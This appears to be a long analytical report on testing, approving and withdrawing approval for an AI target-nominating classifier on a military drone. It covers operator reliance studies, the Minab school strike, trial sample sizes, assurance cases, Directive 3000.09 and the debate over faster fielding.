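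Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, they relied on the aid about as much as they should. In a follow-up experiment, participants were better at telling friend from foe when a symbol on the display faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer and reliability instead of showing them separately.

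Telling the October drone's operator how reliable nominations are is therefore an easy precaution, but the figure has to match the day's conditions. On a typical mission 78 per cent of nominations are correct, but in harvest traffic with one fewer enemy tank, only 47 per cent are. By the formula above, the operator should demand four times as much evidence on the harvest day. An operator who still believes the 78 per cent he was told will approve too many false nominations.

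### Shooting decisions with AI labels

A more recent experiment found no sign that people gave an aid any weight. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian military cadets 12 video clips each, about 20 seconds long. Each cadet played a gunner who was protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip a stranger approached the patrol, sometimes with a rifle or pistol and sometimes with a camera or phone. Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

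The labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to disregard the labels, but warn against assuming that the same would happen in battle.

If operators behaved like the cadets when using the October drone, wrong nominations would do little harm, but the classifier would also be of little use beyond drawing attention to a vehicle. There are reasons to doubt that they would. The cadets could see what the stranger was holding, whereas a vehicle 1,500 metres away may be a blur, and people have more reason to rely on software when they cannot see for themselves. The experiment was also modest in size, so it could have missed a small effect. It produced 972 decisions, but 12 decisions by one cadet are not 12 independent trials.

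The Vals study of AI models that marked civilian objects as targets left out human oversight, so it cannot show how many of those errors an operator would have caught.

### The claim that cued analysts exceed 95 per cent

The best-known evidence for pairing people with software comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose officers helped develop Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI for targeting, described a recent test. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software alone reached 44 per cent precision and analysts alone about 85 per cent. When the software showed the analysts where to look, they exceeded 95 per cent. They also finished in about 60 minutes instead of more than 320, because they no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery.

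If "precision" has its usual meaning, the share of reports that are right, then 44 of every 100 places the software marked were real targets and 56 were not. If the analysts kept all 44, they accepted at most two of the 56 mistakes, so they rejected about 96 per cent of them. That is better than the 90 per cent that the October limit assumes operators reject.

But precision doesn't account for targets that nobody reported. If the software marks only 60 of 100 targets and the analysts look only at what it marks, they will miss the other 40, however precise their reports are. O'Callaghan referred to "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which could also mean the share of targets found.

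Nobody has published the number of images or analysts, the kinds of target, or whether the same analysts worked with and without the software. It is also unclear whether the images included any friendly vehicles. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with members of the corps and its contractors, describes how the system was developed but omits technical details because the system is still in use. It reports that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve them.

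The claim is therefore reasonable evidence that software can save analysts time and that analysts can reject many of its mistakes. But it doesn't support any particular figure for the October operator, who watches live video and may have only seconds to decide.

### The strike on the school in Minab

An American missile hit the school in Minab in February 2026. The case is relevant to the value of a human check, although no vehicle was involved. People who have looked into it disagree about AI's role.

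*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a March article for Semafor (Albergotti, 2026), cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They blamed those who gather intelligence and compile target lists for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error and even an internet search could have prevented it.

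In September, Bloomberg put some of the blame on how people used the software, citing anonymous officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal review. According to Zee News' summary of that report, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the officials described a series of preventable lapses, including outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Preparing target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. No member of the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

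Palantir denies that its software was to blame and said it was not responsible for supplying the data or finding flaws in the intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the Pentagon has not released its full investigation and that the reporting does not establish that AI chose the school by itself.

All of these accounts are consistent with people having left a wrong entry in a database. Palantir may be right that its software worked as designed, but staff may still have relied on it for a check it was not designed to make. How much that reliance contributed remains in dispute, and anonymous accounts of an unpublished review cannot settle it.

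Officials reviewed the building several times but never corrected the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times report about the analyst's unseen note. A second review will usually repeat the first one's mistake if it relies on the same wrong record.

The October drone has a similar weakness. Its classifier and its operator both rely on headquarters' statement that no friendly unit in the sector has T-72s. If the statement is wrong, the classifier will nominate a friendly T-72, and the operator will look closely, see a T-72 and approve. The 90 per cent catch rate does not apply to such errors, and the operator may catch none of them. Testers should write down what information each check uses, and ask operators and developers separately which errors they expect the other to catch. In a trial, they can also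 put a friendly T-72 in the sector, report its position by radio, and see whether the warning reaches the operator in time.

### A field trial of the pair

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A trial can measure whether human approval is enough for a particular classifier.

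**Sample size.** Testing the pair's limit of 0.033 per cent directly would take 8,986 encounters with friendly vehicles and no wrongful attack. It is easier to test the classifier and the operators separately. The classifier must complete its 898 encounters without a false nomination. To show that they approve no more than one in ten false nominations of friendly vehicles, the operators must see 29 of them and approve none ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). If each test gives 95 per cent confidence, there is at least 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold, and therefore that their product, the pair's limit, holds too. Operators whose true approval rate is 5 per cent would pass this test only 23 per cent of the time, so a fairer test would be longer and allow some errors.

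A classifier exactly at its limit falsely nominates one friendly vehicle per 100 missions, so testers would need about 2,900 missions to see 29 false nominations, which would take far too long. Instead, they can insert recordings of real false nominations into the video that operators watch. If there are too few, they can lower the classifier's threshold on old recordings until more friendly vehicles pass it. Those are the vehicles the classifier came closest to getting wrong, so they make better test cases than a random sample of friendly vehicles.

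Operators who see a false nomination every few minutes will become suspicious and catch more of them than they would on a mission. To avoid this, the testers could show each operator about four missions' worth of video, with some 400 vehicles and 10 nominations: 8 correct, 1 of a civilian vehicle and 1 of a friendly one. This keeps the share of correct nominations close to the usual 78 per cent, but each operator provides only one useful result, so the trial needs at least 29 operators.

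Using fewer operators weakens the evidence. If six operators judge five false nominations each, and judgments by the same operator have a correlation of 0.3, the 30 judgments provide about as much evidence as 14 independent ones. Even if the operators approve none of the nominations, the upper bound on the approval rate is then about 20 per cent, twice the limit.

Some of the **friendly vehicles** in the test should look like the enemy's. In another experiment that Bryant describes, participants fired on friends more often when a friend might have a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. The October drone's test should therefore include CV90s with overhead cages like those on enemy tanks, if the claim is meant to cover CV90s with such cages.

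People tend to see what they expect. Bryant reports that 28 Canadian reservists in a simulated village misidentified marginally more friends and neutrals as hostile when they were told to expect a threat. Greitzer and Andrews (2008) argue in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* that training should counter such expectations. In a trial, the testers should vary the number of enemy tanks between sessions, include some sessions with none, and keep the number from both the operators and the staff beside them. They should also repeat some sessions with a briefing that enemy armour is nearby, since operators will often hear that on real missions.

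**Realistic tempo.** Probasco reports that army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, and that the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell has roughly 20 people. If each decision took only one person, each could take 72 seconds. If operators will have 20 seconds on missions, a trial that gives them two minutes will overstate how many errors they catch. Operators should also perform their other usual duties during the trial. They should have their usual radios and position reports, with the usual delays, because these checks are the least likely to share the classifier's mistakes.

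In the rifle-aid experiments, the way the aid was switched on and presented its answer affected how much people trusted it, though generally not how much they relied on it. Operators in the trial should therefore use the same screen and controls as on missions, and a new display is a reason to repeat at least part of the trial.

**Operators without the classifier.** A second group of operators should search the same video without the classifier. De Visser and Du Bosq, who placed bright markers of varying reliability over tanks in simulated grassland, were concerned that unreliable cues may leave people worse off than no cues. Comparing the two groups shows whether the classifier has this effect, and whether operators who use it stop searching for tanks it does not mark. Testers also need the second group to tell whether a wrongful attack rate of 0.2 per cent is better than the rate operators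 would have had without the classifier.

A trial cannot reproduce the consequences of a mistake in combat. The operators know that nobody will die if they approve the wrong vehicle, which may make them more willing to approve. They also know that a tank they miss will not fire on friendly forces, which may make them less willing. The testers therefore cannot assume that the result errs on the safe side.

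## Approving the classifier for use and withdrawing approval

If the October drone's classifier passes its acceptance test and its operators pass their trial, someone with authority still has to decide whether those results justify using the classifier on missions. That person needs to see how each result supports the claim, accept the remaining risk, and specify which changes would cancel the approval.

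### An assurance case for the October drone

An assurance case sets out this reasoning in writing so that others can check it for flaws. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a claim is true. The argument is the part people most often leave out. For example, the evidence of no false nominations in 898 encounters supports the claim that the classifier falsely nominates at most 0.33 per cent of friendly vehicles only if the encounters were independent and took place in the conditions that the claim covers.

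Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, want a single case because separate teams can each approve a system and still miss a fault. For example, a cyber team may check a robot's software for known weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanics. Neither may notice that a deceptive image can make the robot move dangerously.

For the October drone, the top claim could be that the classifier and its operator cause no more than one wrongful attack on a friendly vehicle in 1,000 missions. It depends on five others:

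| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier falsely nominates at most 1 in 300 friendly vehicles | No false nominations in 898 encounters | The same few vehicles appeared repeatedly |
| Operators approve at most one in ten of those nominations | 29 operators judged one each and approved none | They knew that nobody would die |
| The drone encounters three friendly vehicles per mission on average | September's position reports | A new unit arrives |
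| Missions stay inside the operating envelope | Daily checks | The checklist omits something, such as a new cage |
| No friendly unit in the sector operates T-72s or T-90s | A statement from headquarters | Nobody knows how often such statements are wrong |

If all five are true, 1,000 missions produce 3,000 friendly encounters, ten false nominations and one wrongful attack.

The statement from headquarters is the weakest part of the system. Suppose that on 2 missions in 100 the drone encounters a friendly T-72 that headquarters does not know about. If the classifier nominates 95 per cent of these tanks and operators, who rely on the same statement, approve every nomination, there would be 19 wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions. To keep wrongful attacks to 1 in 1,000 missions, the drone could encounter such a tank on no more than about 1 mission in 950, even if the classifier and operators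 made no other errors. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 2,800 missions without such an encounter.

Another 10,000 encounters with CV90s would not strengthen this link. Requiring the operator to call the local brigade before approving an attack on any T-72 would help more. If the call identifies nine out of ten friendly tanks, headquarters can be wrong ten times as often without increasing the number of wrongful attacks.

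The people who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, so they may collect evidence for each claim without looking hard for evidence against it. The approver should therefore ask somebody outside the project to try to refute the case.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. The article prescribes no procedure or error rate, and does not require the state to publish its findings.

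Reviewers of a vehicle classifier would have to determine whether forces using it as intended can distinguish military objectives from civilian objects. They would need the false nomination rate for civilian vehicles in the intended conditions, and evidence of what operators do with false nominations. They should also state how much time they assume operators will have.

It is debatable whether software that only nominates targets is a "weapon, means or method of warfare". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A cautious state would review the October classifier either way, since its errors can lead to deaths.

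The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's policy requires legal reviews when it acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### Directive 3000.09 and senior review

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The same classifier can therefore fall into different categories:

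| Use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed drone shows nominations to an analyst | Outside the directive | No |
| An operator selects one nominated tank for a missile to attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator orders a munition to attack any T-72 it finds in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised system shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |

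The directive lets an operator select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as such a group. An operator who gives the order "attack those four tanks" has therefore selected the targets. If the order is "attack T-72s", the machine selects them, and no operator checks its nominations.

Senior officials review the system twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. At the second review, they must verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the system under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that somebody is monitoring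 for changes in its environment, inputs and use. Lawyers must also have completed a legal review before fielding. Further exemptions cover supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A semi-autonomous weapon that does not need senior review must still undergo rigorous testing. The directive requires the results to meet a standard consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and it defines minimising failures as reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure, so someone still has to set one, such as the October drone's limit of 1 in 300.

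The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers and on legal reviews, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. But outsiders can do little to check how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

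### The June 2026 memorandum

The version of Directive 3000.09 in force appears to be the one that took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No replacement was publicly known by early December.

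The same memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and asked for a plan that includes a dedicated AI test range if Congress funds it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", so the test methods and range could matter more for a vehicle classifier than new definitions would.

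If the update follows CSIS's proposal, software like the October classifier could need senior review even when an operator approves every attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited revision.

### British policy and the UN talks

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into instructions for those who develop and use it. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, so it covers the October classifier whether or not lawyers regard the software as a weapon. Under the principle of reliability, systems must perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry must keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system moves to a new context. Continuing review suits a classifier better than a single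 approval before fielding, but project teams still have to decide which error rates are acceptable.

States discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed on guiding principles in 2019. One is that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying such weapons. The principles do not specify an error rate or how to measure one. The states' expert group had until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of a further agreement.

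### Changes that void an approval

Under Directive 3000.09, an earlier senior approval does not cover a modified weapon if the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. "Substantially" leaves room for argument, and a project team under pressure will tend to find that a change is small. It is better to list the changes in the approval itself. The list for the October drone could read:

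| Change | What the old evidence no longer supports | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All error rates, and how many errors operators catch | Regression test, full acceptance test, new operator trial |
| New camera | The same | Full acceptance test with new footage, new operator trial |
| New theatre | The same, plus the mix of vehicles and the statement from headquarters | New limits, full acceptance test there, new operator trial |
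| New season | All error rates, and how many errors operators catch | Full acceptance test in that season, new operator trial |
| Enemy T-80s arrive | The detection rate for enemy tanks as a whole | Encounters with T-80s only |
| Friendly CV90s get cages | The false nomination rate for those CV90s | Encounters with caged CV90s, or their exclusion |

The operator trial appears so often because operators passed it on a particular set of false nominations. If a new version of the classifier mistakes different vehicles for tanks, operators may catch fewer of its errors, even if it makes no more errors than the old version.

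A new enemy vehicle, such as the T-80, can require the least retesting of any change. If the software stays the same and no friendly unit has T-80s, their arrival does not change how the classifier labels a CV90 or a tractor. If the commander requires the classifier to nominate at least 80 per cent of enemy tanks, correct nominations in all of 14 T-80 encounters would show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this requirement for T-80s ($0.8^{14} \approx 0.044$). If it misses too many and the developers retrain it, the new model version needs the full test.

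With no errors allowed, that test needs 898 friendly encounters and 5,691 civilian ones, or 6,589 in all, not counting enemy tanks. At 100 encounters a day, it would take 66 days, so a test of November conditions that began on 1 November would finish in January. Testers can fly several drones at once or film a year ahead, but last November's footage will not show the cages fitted to vehicles this November. If they can do neither, the commander has to narrow the claim or do without nominations.

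An approval that lapses when the enemy changes tanks offers little protection if nobody is responsible for reporting the new tanks. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

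The approval should name an officer who can withdraw it immediately, without reconvening the officials who granted it. Withdrawing approval can require much less evidence than granting it. A single false nomination in a morning's check is enough. To restore approval, testers should have to explain the error and repeat whatever part of the test it calls into question.

### Testing for regressions after an update

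Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests after each change, using automated tools where feasible, to show that the change has not made critical safety features worse. A September 2026 instruction goes further and links operational evaluation to the Pentagon's automated process for building and delivering software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

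For a classifier, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare them vehicle by vehicle. Suppose they have 3,000 recorded encounters with friendly vehicles:

| | New version does not nominate | New version nominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version does not nominate** | 2,991 | 3 |
| **Old version nominates** | 5 | 1 |

The old version made six false nominations and the new one makes four, so the update looks like an improvement. But it fixed five errors and introduced three. If the two versions were equally good, each of these eight changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance of three or fewer new errors among them would be

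$$\frac{\binom{8}{0}+\binom{8}{1}+\binom{8}{2}+\binom{8}{3}}{2^8} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 36\%$$

so the improvement could easily be luck. Suppose, too, that all three new errors are CV90s filmed from behind, and that the recordings contain 200 such encounters. The new version's rate for them is 1.5 per cent, more than four times the limit, where the old version made no errors. The total alone would have hidden this.

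A regression test takes hours instead of weeks, which makes it a good way to reject an update. It is a poor way to approve one. If $b$ is the share of friendly vehicles that the new version nominates and the old one did not, then

$$f_{\text{new}} \le f_{\text{old}} + b$$

The old version's 898 error-free encounters showed only that $f_{\text{old}}$ is at most 0.33 per cent. That bound already equals the limit and leaves no room for $b$, so the new version needs its own acceptance test on new footage.

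Some updates, such as a security patch to the drone's radio, should not affect the classifier. Testers can confirm this by checking that the classifier gives identical scores on every recording before and after the update. If it does, and the camera feed and display are unchanged, new test flights would add little. The drones can keep flying with the old model version, which is still approved, until a new one passes.

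### The dispute over speed

Anyone who wants new equipment in the field quickly will obviously want to shorten tests that take 66 days. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of systems that detect and stop drones. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must use test results and clearances from other services and agencies to approve systems faster for commanders facing the same threat. They must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a version dated 5 November, officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

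The memorandum covers counter-drone systems, not vehicle classifiers, but its principles could easily spread to other military AI. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* specifies that the services may skip a repeat safety review only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change has created a new risk.

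There is a good case for accepting another service's test results. A base without a working defence may lose people to a drone while officials repeat a test that another service has already done. The testers could instead be studying conditions that nobody has tried. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Deaths caused by late equipment are as hard to trace as those caused by hesitation.

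The October drone shows how strong this case can be. Suppose another brigade has recorded 450 friendly encounters without a false nomination, which gives an upper bound of 0.66 per cent on the false-nomination rate, twice the limit. Completing the test locally would take a month, and in that time the drone would fly 300 missions and encounter 900 friendly vehicles. If the true rate is 0.66 per cent and operators catch nine errors in ten, using the classifier that month would lead to about 0.6 wrongful attacks on friendly vehicles. If the classifier also helps operators find one extra tank on every second mission, they would miss 150 tanks by waiting. Leaving civilian vehicles aside, the commander should wait only if a wrongful attack is more than 250 times as bad as a missed tank.

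Critics can object that this calculation assumes the other brigade's evidence applies here. Suppose that brigade's CV90s had no cages but the local ones do, and the true rate is therefore 10 per cent. The same month then produces nine wrongful attacks, and waiting is better if a wrongful attack is more than about 17 times as bad as a missed tank. Two commanders can face the same threat with different vehicles, backgrounds and cameras. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was using criteria meant to cover missiles worldwide. Requiring officials to sign an explanation whenever they refuse may also discourage them from refusing when they have a vague but justified doubt about whether the evidence applies.

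The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well evidence transfers, and a small local test can settle part of it. If the false nomination rate were 10 per cent, the morning check on 60 friendly vehicles would almost certainly reveal it. If the commander will accept a rate of 0.66 per cent for a month, an error-free check makes it much more reasonable to rely on the other brigade's results. An interim approval should expire at the end of the month, exclude any vehicles missing from both tests, and require testers to continue the full test in the meantime.

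Even small tests need people to run and review them, and the Pentagon's capacity for independent review has shrunk. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' tests of major weapons. Directive 3000.09 also requires it to judge whether tests of autonomous weapons under its oversight are rigorous enough. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports, citing GAO, that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. Staffing later partly recovered.

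Hegseth's memorandum on the cuts projected savings of $300 million a year and promised greater efficiency. The services conduct their own tests, so a smaller central office need not mean fewer test flights. But the services also want their programmes to succeed, which is why an outside office checks their work. With fewer staff, an independent tester is less likely to have time to ask whether another service's evidence fits the case at hand, though the staffing figures do not show that anyone has approved an unsafe system as a result.

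GAO has criticised slow testing as well as the loss of testers. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for updating the Pentagon's test policies so that troops receive weapons sooner. A Senate proposal would give a new command for autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could mean that systems are repaired sooner after failing a test. It would also let the command that wants a system decide whether it works, unless somebody outside the command reviews the results.
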